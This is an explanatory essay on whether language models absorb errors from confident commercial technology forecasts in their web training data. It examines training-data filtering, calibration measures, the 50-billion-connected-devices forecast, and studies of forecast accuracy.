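# How Language Models Absorb Confident Numeric Forecasts from Commercial Web Text

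## The claim that models inherit commercial forecasts, and the terms needed to test it

A commercial forecast is a numeric prediction for a stated date, made by a party that gains when people believe it or buy it. Vendors publish forecasts about the markets they sell into, and market-research firms publish headline figures to sell the reports behind them. One famous forecast predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Language models learn mostly from web text, which contains many such forecasts. The inheritance claim is that models' predictions about technology share the errors of the commercial forecasts in their training text.

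The claim that language models inherit forecasts from commercial web text is plausible but hard to check. As of December 2026, no known study traces a model's technology forecast back to commercial pages. Researchers have studied parts of the path from page to forecast, however, so it makes sense to start by following one forecast along it.

### From press release to answer

In March 2025 the market-research firm Grand View Research (2025) announced that the global AI market is "expected to reach USD 1811.75 billion by 2030", growing 36.6% a year from 2024. The press release, which advertises the full report, gives no range or probability.

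Two decimal places on a figure in billions imply precision to the nearest ten million dollars, but rival firms' forecasts differ by hundreds of billions. MarkNtel Advisors' *Artificial Intelligence Market Achieves USD 214 Billion in 2024* puts the 2030 market at 863.79 billion, less than half of Grand View's figure. MarketsandMarkets starts from almost the same 2024 base, 214.6 billion, and arrives at 1,339.1 billion. More than half of the gap between those two arises because MarkNtel's figure is exactly 214 billion compounded at 32.19% for five years, while MarketsandMarkets compounds for six. The firms may also define the market differently, but headline figures circulate without their definitions.

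Developers usually keep secret how they process such a page, but the Allen Institute for AI releases the training data for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. The team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, ending on 31 December 2024. The Grand View release came two months too late to be included, so the steps described here apply to an earlier release like it. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, stray symbols, internal repetition and languages other than English cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. A press release in tidy English would probably pass them all. None of the filters checks statements against the facts, and it is hard to see how one could check a statement about 2030.

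Then the team removed duplicates, which matters here because press releases spread by copying. They deleted exact copies, near-copies such as the same text under two sites' headers, and repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more, which left 9.7 billion documents. A release that fifty sites reprint whole therefore counts roughly once. But Grand View's forecast sentence is only about 200 characters long, so if fifty journalists each quote it in their own articles, all fifty quotations can remain in the data.

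A small classifier next gave every page a quality score. It had learned to distinguish chat transcripts, instructions and plain-language explanations from a sample of ordinary web text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) states that "quality" in such filters means predicted usefulness for training, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues used the score to decide how often to sample each page. In their example curve, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times, so a release could be repeated several times or left out, depending on its score.

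Web pages made up 76.1% of the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Developers still rely on web text. *MobileLLM-R2* (November 2026) draws on three collections derived from Common Crawl, though its developers also removed documents that a text-comparison model scored as nearly identical in meaning. That step might also remove some reworded copies of a forecast.

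The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of all this text. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code, questions and answers, and web pages, followed by another on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so, first with example answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Many of those rewards depend on an automatic check, and a forecast for 2030 cannot be checked yet.

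An assistant asked how big the AI market will be in 2030 might answer "about 1.8 trillion dollars" from what it absorbed in pretraining, or it might search the web, find the release and quote it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), answers carried between one and eight citations on average, mostly to pages that the search had returned. Company pages can dominate those citations. They supplied about 78% of the 149,912 citations in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), although that sample tracked the visibility of brands, which would be expected to favor company pages. To test the inheritance claim, an experimenter has to switch search off, or at least record what it returned. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether the assistant learned a figure in training or copied it from a search result.

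### Why a model can learn a number without learning whether it was right

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the real continuations more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)],$$

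where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ is the model's. The state of the world appears nowhere in this formula.

Suppose ten pages in the training data state the size of the AI market in 2030, five with Grand View's figure, three with MarketsandMarkets' and two with MarkNtel's, and treat each figure as a single token. The loss is lowest, at about 1.03, when the model gives the three figures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A model that put 90% on MarkNtel's figure and 5% on each of the others would have a loss of about 2.42, even if MarkNtel later turned out to be right. Training would push it back toward the 50/30/20 split unless the data included new text, such as pages from 2031 that report the real figure.

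Kalai and colleagues list this under "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that large collections of text contain many errors, which base models may reproduce. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Whether it does the same for market forecasts is much less clear, because a human rater can't yet look up a rebuttal to a 2030 market size as they could for a conspiracy theory.

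However, a model predicts each token from all the text before it. The best prediction after the opening lines of a market-research press release is the sort of number such releases contain, but it may be quite different after the opening of a sceptical essay. So a base model could learn the vendor's figure as something vendors write, without producing it everywhere. The formula does not determine which of these contexts an assistant's answer resembles, so that has to be tested empirically.

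### Overconfidence and directional bias

People who say that models "inherit the hype" may mean that the models' forecasts are overconfident, or that they are too high. These are different faults that need separate measurements.

Overconfidence means probabilities too extreme, or ranges too narrow, for the accuracy achieved. Directional bias means errors that fall mostly on one side. Suppose a market turns out to be worth 1,000 billion dollars. One forecaster had said 1,400 billion, with a 90% range of 800 to 2,000. Another had said 1,020 billion, with a 90% range of 1,010 to 1,030. The forecaster who said 1,400 was well off, but the range was honest about how far off the estimate might be. The one who said 1,020 was almost exactly right and still missed, because the range was absurdly narrow. Now imagine a hundred such markets. If the wide-range forecaster's estimates were nearly always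 too high but the ranges still held the outcome about 90 times, that would be directional bias without overconfidence. If the narrow-range forecaster kept missing by a little, too low about as often as too high, that would be overconfidence without directional bias. (One case establishes neither. Anyone can be unlucky once.)

Psychologists have made a similar distinction in people. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates overestimation, which is thinking one's performance better than it was, from overprecision, which is being too certain of one's beliefs. Moore and Healy objected that the most popular experimental design, in which people state how sure they are of each answer, cannot distinguish the two. As evidence of overprecision, they cite earlier studies in which ranges that people were 90% sure of contained the right answer less than half the time.

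Language models show a comparable shortfall. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for 99% ranges on estimation questions, and the ranges contained the true number 65% of the time on average. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes, for statistical intervals in general, that low coverage can come from intervals that are too narrow or centred in the wrong place. Epstein and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that the models behave as if the tails of their own distributions did not exist. For technology forecasts, it would also be useful to know whether the true numbers that fell outside the ranges were above or below them.

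### Calibration, calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration is the standard for forecasts stated as probabilities. It means that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Kalai and colleagues take their definition from the statistician Philip Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days to which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability.

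Calibration error measures the departure from this ideal. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use the common version, expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

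The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $o_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance and six happen, the calibration error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Each of the six events that happened adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, and each of the four that did not adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the Brier score is 0.33. Forecasting 60% for each event would give a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Forecasting 50% for each would score 0.25, which is also better than 0.33.

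In this example, overconfidence adds 0.09 to the Brier score, which is the difference between 0.33 and 0.24 and the square of the calibration gap. The remaining 0.24 arises because someone who says 60% ten times, though perfectly calibrated, has not distinguished the events that will happen from the ones that won't. A forecaster who could do that perfectly would score zero. A model can therefore be well calibrated but not very informative, or improve its Brier score with no change in calibration.

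Both measures discard the sign of the error. If the forecaster had said 30% and six of the ten events had happened, the calibration error would again be 0.3. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) criticizes calibration metrics in general for this, because a model with a given error could be optimistic, pessimistic or neither. Subtracting the share of events that happened from the average forecast keeps the sign, giving +0.3 for the 90% forecaster and −0.3 for the 30% one.

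Averaging signed errors reveals directional bias only if a "yes" means more growth on every question, or less growth on every question. If half the questions ask whether a technology will reach a target and half ask whether it will fall short, an optimist's probabilities will be too high on one half and too low on the other, and the errors will cancel. A test for directional bias therefore has to code each question by which answer means more growth. Numeric forecasts are easier to test, because one can average the logarithm of forecast divided by outcome and check whether the result is above zero. The logarithm treats a forecast of double the outcome and a forecast of half the outcome as equal and opposite errors.

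### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the inheritance claim comes apart into four premises:

1. Commercial forecasts err in a consistent way.
2. Enough of them reach the training data.
3. Training turns repeated claims into answers.
4. Models do not discount the claims enough by source.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should give all four together only a 41% chance, which is a reason to examine each one separately.

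Forecast errors are consistent if they fall on the same side of the outcome. The three forecasts for 2030 above differ, so they cannot all miss by the same amount, but they could all be too high. If the errors in past commercial forecasts were spread evenly above and below the outcomes, that would be strong evidence against this premise. Evidence that independent forecasters had missed by just as much in the same direction would also count against it. A model would then have learned the same error from either group, so the forecasts' commercial origin would not explain the error.

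"Enough" in the premise about training data depends on what else the data contains. Ten thousand copies of a forecast may matter little if a million pages discuss the same quantity more cautiously. The premise fails if a search of an open collection such as Olmo's finds few commercial forecasts left after filtering, or finds them far outnumbered by pages that report what happened. It would help to weight the count by how often the training mix repeats each page, because some pages appear seven times.

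There is little doubt that models can store numbers. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for specific historical values of economic and financial variables, and it often reproduced them almost verbatim if they came from before its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) summarises this result and adds that instructions to respect the historical boundary did not prevent the recall. But those were recorded values, on which sources presumably agree. The idea that repeating a forecast in training text leads a model to give it as an answer would look doubtful if researchers planted many copies of a false forecast and the model's answers did not change, or if models built their estimates from sales and growth data and reached different figures. Because models can recall past values, a model tested on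 questions that resolved before the cutoff may simply remember the outcome, which would hide any inherited error.

The premise about sources concerns provenance, or where a claim came from, including who published it, when, and with what interest. A careful reader applies a source discount, an adjustment for the source's past accuracy or interest. If a firm's earlier forecasts had run 50% above the outcomes, the reader might divide its new figure of 1,811.75 billion by 1.5 to get roughly 1,208 billion. A model that made adjustments of about the right size unprompted would be evidence against the premise, and so would a model that ignored vendors' figures altogether. Recognizing the source is not enough, because pretraining rewards a model for learning how vendors write, which helps it predict their next sentence, and a model can learn that without learning how often vendors are wrong.

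### Errors that have nothing to do with commercial text

Evidence that models' technology forecasts are both overconfident and too high would fit the inheritance claim but would not establish it, because a model could have either bias for other reasons.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model will make errors even when its training text contains none, and that it is especially likely to get facts wrong when they follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A wrong number from a model may therefore be invented rather than copied from an error in its training text.

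Post-training is the main suspected cause of overconfidence. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, and counted wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. The base version of Mistral-7B made 97 such errors and the post-trained version made 1,366. Across the five pairs, the increase ranged from 10-fold to 35-fold. The chat format explains some of the increase, but three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors when given the same bare prompts as their base versions. These are fairly small models answering trivia, so the multipliers may not carry over to forecasts. But each pair shares its pretraining, so commercial text in the pretraining data cannot by itself explain the increase.

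Researchers have offered several explanations for the effect, none of which involves commercial text. *BaseCal* (2026) lists overlap between finetuning and pretraining data, biased rewards, a collapse of preferences onto a few answers, and forgetting. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds the conversational format, since post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally capable one that sometimes abstains.

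Post-training may also shift the direction of errors, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Cho and Koshiyama asked models for the probability that something succeeds and, separately, for the probability that it fails. They computed a score, success − (100 − failure), and read positive values as optimism, which made 14 of 16 models optimistic and two pessimistic. But the formula equals success plus failure minus 100, so it measures only whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 100%. A model that gives 70% success and 50% failure scores +20, and so does one that gives 50% success and 70% failure. A consistent optimist that gives 80% success and 20% failure when the true odds are even scores zero.

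Their comparison of base and post-trained models is still informative on that narrower reading. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Training that comes after the web text can evidently change a model's probability judgments substantially, and in opposite directions for different developers.

An assistant's overconfidence is poor evidence that it inherited commercial forecasts, because a wrong figure could come from the web text while the certainty with which the assistant states it comes from post-training. Errors biased in the same direction as the commercial forecasts would be better evidence, particularly if the base model already made them. An experiment that varied the commercial text and held everything else fixed would be better still.

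## How accurate commercial technology forecasts are and how many reach training data

The first two premises of the inheritance claim are that commercial forecasts err in a consistent way and that enough of them reach the training data. The forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020 is a useful first test because the date has passed and several firms have since counted the devices.

### Fifty billion devices by 2020

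IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016) traces the figure to Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of the network-equipment maker Ericsson, who gave it to shareholders in 2010. Cisco, which also makes network equipment, published the same number in a white paper, *The Internet of Things* (Evans, 2011).

IoT Analytics' *IoT Market* (2014) compared the main forecasts of the time for the number of internet of things (IoT) devices, meaning everyday objects with a network connection. It questioned the objectivity of Cisco's and Ericsson's forecasts because both companies would sell more equipment if the devices appeared. Their forecasts were the highest in the comparison, and the lowest was 18 billion. RCR Wireless' *Reality Check* (2016) lists even higher forecasts from two other companies, Morgan Stanley's of 75 billion and IBM's of 1 trillion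 by 2015.

Cisco differed from the research firms in its method as well as its interest in the outcome. The research firms worked from the top down, using figures such as devices per person, while Cisco took 50 uses for connected objects, calculated each one and scaled it up to a worldwide rollout. Cisco's method estimates how many devices there would be if every use caught on, and some never do, so a disinterested analyst who used it might also have forecast too many.

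Cisco (2013) later expressed the forecast as a rate, saying that 80 things a second were joining the internet in 2013 and that more than 250 a second would join by 2020. If the rate had risen steadily, about 42 billion things would have joined over those eight years, which matches the forecast total if roughly 8 billion were connected at the start. But the predicted rate was wrong. *State of IoT 2025* (IoT Business News, 2025) reproduces recent IoT Analytics figures that put the number of IoT devices at 18.5 billion in 2024 and 21.1 billion in 2025. That is a net gain of about 82 a second, close to Cisco's estimate for 2013. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Cisco also counted phones and may not have subtracted discarded devices.

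By 2016 both forecasters had lowered their forecasts. Evans, who had left Cisco, expected 30 billion devices by 2020, and Ericsson expected 28 billion by 2021. People kept citing 50 billion, which surprised even Evans. He told IEEE Spectrum that people "latch onto numbers that seem really hard to fathom".

Copying also introduced new errors. Netimperative's *Connected devices ‘to grow four-fold by 2014’* (2012) gives 2014 in its headline but 2020 in its first sentence for the same growth. It also describes the growth as more than fourfold, but its current figure of about 14 billion would make it 3.6-fold. Histories of these forecasts also disagree. IEEE Spectrum dates IBM's forecast of a trillion to 2012, and RCR Wireless dates it to 2010. Deduplication would leave all of these versions in a training set.

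### What the later counts showed

IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) counted 21.7 billion active connected devices at the end of 2020. About 12 billion were IoT devices, and the rest were phones, laptops and computers. ABI Research's *By 2026, Cellular IoT Devices Will Hit a Global Total* (2020) put IoT devices at only 6.6 billion, 840 million of them on cellular networks. Zawya's *Global cellular IoT connections grew 12%* reports that Berg Insight counted 1.74 billion on cellular networks, about twice as many. The cellular counts matter because Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion included about 20 billion cellular IoT connections, according to Hunn's *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*.

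| Forecast for 2020 | Count for 2020 | What the count covers | Forecast ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion devices | 21.7 billion (IoT Analytics) | All connected devices, including phones and computers | 2.3 |
| 50 billion devices | about 12 billion (IoT Analytics) | IoT devices only | 4.2 |
| 50 billion devices | 6.6 billion (ABI Research) | IoT devices only | 7.6 |
| 20 billion cellular IoT connections | 1.74 billion (Berg Insight, in Zawya) | Cellular IoT subscribers | 11 |
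| 20 billion cellular IoT connections | 0.84 billion (ABI Research) | Cellular IoT devices | 24 |

The top row is the fairest test of the headline figure, because Ericsson and Cisco both counted phones. Comparing 50 billion with IoT devices alone makes the forecast look at least about twice as bad as it was. But the cellular part of the forecast, the part closest to Ericsson's own business, was off by a factor of at least 11.

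A loose enough definition of "connected device" could even make the forecast correct. Cisco's list of "things" included tires, roads, supermarket shelves and cattle. IEEE Spectrum said manufacturers would ship 10.4 billion RFID tags (cheap radio labels that a scanner can read) in 2016. At that rate, they would ship more than 50 billion tags in five years, enough to meet the forecast if every tagged item counted as a connected device.

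Definitions also shift within one firm. ABI Research's *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014) put the number of wireless connected devices above 16 billion in 2014. Phones, PCs and other "hub" devices made up 44% of these, which leaves about 9 billion other devices. ABI's count of IoT devices in 2020 was only 6.6 billion. The number of connected objects is very unlikely to have fallen, so ABI was almost certainly counting something narrower. Its forecast of 40.9 billion therefore can't be scored against its later count.

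Connected devices are hard to count even with a fixed definition. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) attributes the spread of estimates to "arithmetic and avarice". For the arithmetic, firms add up sales and subtract the devices that people have replaced or thrown away, but they often can't tell how many devices owners ever connected. An analyst at the research firm IHS Markit guessed that owners connect 90% of phones and other communications devices, and perhaps 50% of internet-capable car gadgets.

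The more modest forecasts were also too high. Cisco's *Sizes, Shapes and Screens, Oh My*, which starts from 2015 data, forecast 26.3 billion devices and connections for 2020, 21% above IoT Analytics' total. The Register (2015) presented Gartner's forecast of nearly 21 billion as a rebuke to the "50 billion things" camp. Gartner left out phones and computers, so its forecast should be compared with the number of IoT devices, which it overestimated by about 73%. It was also 38% above the 15.1 billion IoT connections that GSMA Intelligence's *IoT market update* gives for 2021, a year later.

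The forecast was too high in every like-for-like comparison here, which is directional bias. However, this is weaker evidence than it appears because the forecasters were not independent. Hunn writes that most analysts supported Ericsson's position, with estimates between 30 and 50 billion. One shared mistake about how fast people would connect things could have caused all of the misses.

### Larger samples of forecasts

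People remember the 50 billion forecast partly because it failed, so it can't show how accurate commercial forecasts are in general. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast predicted its accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant influence. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they were short-range rather than long-range. The connected-device forecasts fit the second finding, since Cisco's five-year forecast missed by 21% and the ten-year one by 130%.

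Two of their other results count against the first premise. Forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as those from other sources, so forecasters outside the market were not obviously more accurate. Forecasts were also as likely to overestimate the time until an event as to underestimate it, as one would expect from forecasters with no directional bias.

If Fye and colleagues measured timing only for events that had occurred, their result leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, those of events that never happened. Scoring the timing of those forecasts requires an assumption about when the events will happen. Forecasting when a technology will arrive also differs from forecasting the size of its market. Connected thermostats arrived roughly on time, but there were still far fewer connected devices than Ericsson expected.

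Forecasters with nothing to sell have also done badly. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. If this pattern holds, software forecasts may have smaller errors than the average technology forecast.

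*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. The magazine's editors, who consulted experts, expected each to have a profound impact on the economy soon. Funk looked up how large the markets had become, mostly by 2015. Seven of the terms were too vague to match to any market. Of the other 33, four had sales above 10 billion dollars and 14 had sales below 100 million. The editors had not chosen smartphones (400 billion dollars), cloud computing (175 billion) or tablets (60 billion).

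These errors go in both directions, with too much hope for nanowires and none at all for smartphones. Funk attributes them to a habit of thinking that new products flow from scientific breakthroughs, a habit common in universities. That is a systematic error with no commercial motive behind it. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the magazine, because Funk chose the missed technologies with hindsight.)

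Funk's measurements also rely on commercial figures, because the market sizes came from firms that sell market reports, including Gartner and MarketsandMarkets. Funk used historical data rather than forecasts, but even historical figures can differ greatly. Funk put the internet of things market at 130 billion dollars in 2015. In IoT Analytics' comparison, MarketsandMarkets gave 129 billion for 2014, while the research firm IDC gave 2.3 trillion. If Funk had used IDC's figure, the magazine's biggest miss would have been the internet of things rather than the smartphone. Researchers who score a model's market forecasts will have the same problem, because the firms that sell forecasts often supply the outcome data too.

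No systematic study appears to have compared commercial and disinterested forecasters on the same questions about technology. The closest is a 2013 survey of more than 1,600 experts about the future of the internet of things. Janna Anderson of Elon University, who worked on it, told IEEE Spectrum that people whose income depended on enthusiastic predictions were more likely to make them. That supports a link between financial interest and optimism. Whether the enthusiasts were less accurate is a separate question, as forecasts of AI show.

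### Forecasts of AI, where the interested parties did better

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and Todd judged that they did so only slightly.

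Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

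Revenue is the closest of Todd's measures to a commercial market forecast, and forecasts of it were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed 100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at 38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about 65 billion. Lowering every optimistic AI revenue forecast would have made some of them less accurate.

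One possible explanation is that company leaders have inside information as well as a commercial interest in their forecasts. They see models before release and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so their forecasts are partly plans. Ericsson and Cisco had much less control over whether people would buy connected devices such as thermostats.

Todd's scoring is limited evidence because it covers one technology in one period of fast progress, and most of the forecasts depended on the same trend, so they were likely to miss together. The AI forecasts also seem only "slightly" off partly because their horizons were short. By Todd's rule of thumb, what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months, up to three times as long. In 2010, Ericsson forecast 50 billion devices within ten years. IoT Analytics expects IoT devices to pass that number by 2035, which would be 25 years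 after the forecast, or two and a half times as long as Ericsson predicted.

Other evaluations of AI forecasts are less lopsided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly close. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, though they underestimated the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace of progress "just right". However, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts and superforecasters had both underestimated the pace of progress.

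The first premise therefore holds better for some technologies than others. The connected-device forecasts were consistently too high, while recent AI forecasts from outside the companies were mostly too low. This difference can help test the inheritance claim, because a model that inherited its training text's errors should overestimate connected devices and overestimate AI less, or even underestimate it. If a model is equally optimistic about everything, its optimism probably came from somewhere else.

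### How web pages become a training set

Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). It omits pages behind a login, including much of social media. Market-research firms charge for the full report, with its definitions and methods, but give away the press release with the headline number, so the crawler can collect only the press release.

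Most of the crawl never reaches a model. For C4, an early training set that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot, filters cut 1.4 trillion tokens of English by 89%, to 156 billion. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the main rules, which removed lines that did not end in punctuation or had fewer than three words, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages with any word from a list of obscenities. Ettinger and colleagues report that in Olmo 3's much larger pipeline, such rules removed 76% of the pool and the English filter another 2.5%.

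These rules concern a document's form. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) says that by far the most common filters drop whole documents by simple rules, and criticizes them for relying on proxies such as line length and keywords.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of machine-written websites, drew 50.3 million pages from Common Crawl. Only 32% had at least 200 tokens of English body text, and 27.1% of the original pages also passed the quality rules from Dolma, an open training set. So about 85% of the pages that were long enough passed the quality rules. If the sample is typical, a press release of ordinary length has a good chance of passing them too.

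Next, classifiers score each page, and developers choose very different settings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) started with 245 billion raw pages and trained separate quality classifiers for general English, science and code, but used none for mathematics. It describes every filtering decision as a trade between quality and volume. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) sorted samples of open web datasets by subject and found that advertisements, lifestyle news, and entertainment and sports news made up most of them. Its developers cut back the advertising and low-value news, and raised the share of finance, manufacturing and other specialist fields. This may not reduce commercial forecasts at all, because a press release about the market for industrial robots could be classed as finance or manufacturing as easily as advertising.

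Snapshot dates also affect whether training data includes a forecast's outcome. Dodge and colleagues sampled a million web addresses from C4 and estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, the years in which the 50 billion forecast circulated. C4 comes from an April 2019 snapshot, so it can't include a count for 2020, and any model trained only on C4 had the forecast available without the outcome. Olmo 3's snapshots run from mid-2013 to late 2024, so they cover the forecast, its revisions and the counts that followed.

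### How much of the text is commercial

Dodge and colleagues ranked C4's sources by website. The largest was Google's patent site, and the stock-advice site Fool.com was among the top 25. A ranking like this can't show how much of the text is press releases, because companies publish them on hundreds of thousands of small sites.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 formats, or kinds of page. They had a large language model label a sample and trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. They then applied the classifier to 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed rule-based filters and deduplication. The classifier agreed with the large model on about 92% of the pages where the large model was confident.

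They also measured how the mix changed when each of two quality filters kept only the best-scoring tokens, roughly 30 billion. FineWeb-Edu scores a page's educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores its resemblance to a reference collection of mostly conversations with GPT-4. DCLM-fasttext is similar to the classifier that scored Olmo 3's pages.

| Format | Before quality filter (% of tokens) | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
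|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News from organizations, such as press releases | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| "About" pages of organizations | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |

The top four formats, where companies promote themselves, made up 18.8% of the text before quality filtering. FineWeb-Edu cut that share to 8.6% and DCLM-fasttext cut it to 5.1%. These percentages are upper limits on the share that companies wrote in those formats, since universities, charities and governments also publish press releases and "about" pages.

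The shares understate how much a filter removes, because the total shrinks as well. DCLM-fasttext cut organizational news from 6.8 billion tokens (3.4% of 200 billion) to 0.18 billion (0.6% of 30 billion). That is a reduction of about 97%, compared with 85% for the text as a whole. FineWeb-Edu removed about 89% of organizational news, only slightly more than it removed of the text as a whole.

This is evidence against the second premise, at least for developers who filter this strictly. But forecasts can also arrive through personal blogs and comment sections, where people repeat figures they have seen elsewhere, and DCLM-fasttext raised the share of these pages. The filter may therefore remove a vendor's page and keep a blogger's version of the number. In that case, it would remove the forecast's source more effectively than the forecast itself, and a model can't discount a number for its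 source if the text never mentions that source.

The topic labels show the same pattern. Pages about finance and business fell from 7.5% of the text to 3.7% under FineWeb-Edu, but only to 5.9% under DCLM-fasttext. Wettig and colleagues note that their labels do not capture factual errors, so these figures do not distinguish careful estimates from wild ones.

### Machine-written pages

Since 2022, language models have been adding to the web text that later models learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for detector errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

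He and Govindan used a stricter measure, counting only websites whose prose is mostly machine-written. These made up 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The true share is probably higher, because their method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites and misses text from the newest models.

Both studies found more machine-written text on the kinds of sites where one would expect commercial forecasts. Visokay and colleagues found more of it on .com sites than on .gov or .edu sites. They also found more on obscure sites than on prominent ones, with 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites compared with 11.6% on prominent sites. He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites were more likely than others to sell goods and services, and that many shared an owner.

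Neither study looked for forecasts, so what follows is inference. Someone who runs fifty such sites can ask a model for fifty articles on the future of AI, and each may give the same market size in different words. Deduplication would keep them all, and a filter that selects text resembling GPT-4's answers might even rank them higher. If the figure came from the model's own training data, the next model would learn it from pages that no vendor wrote.

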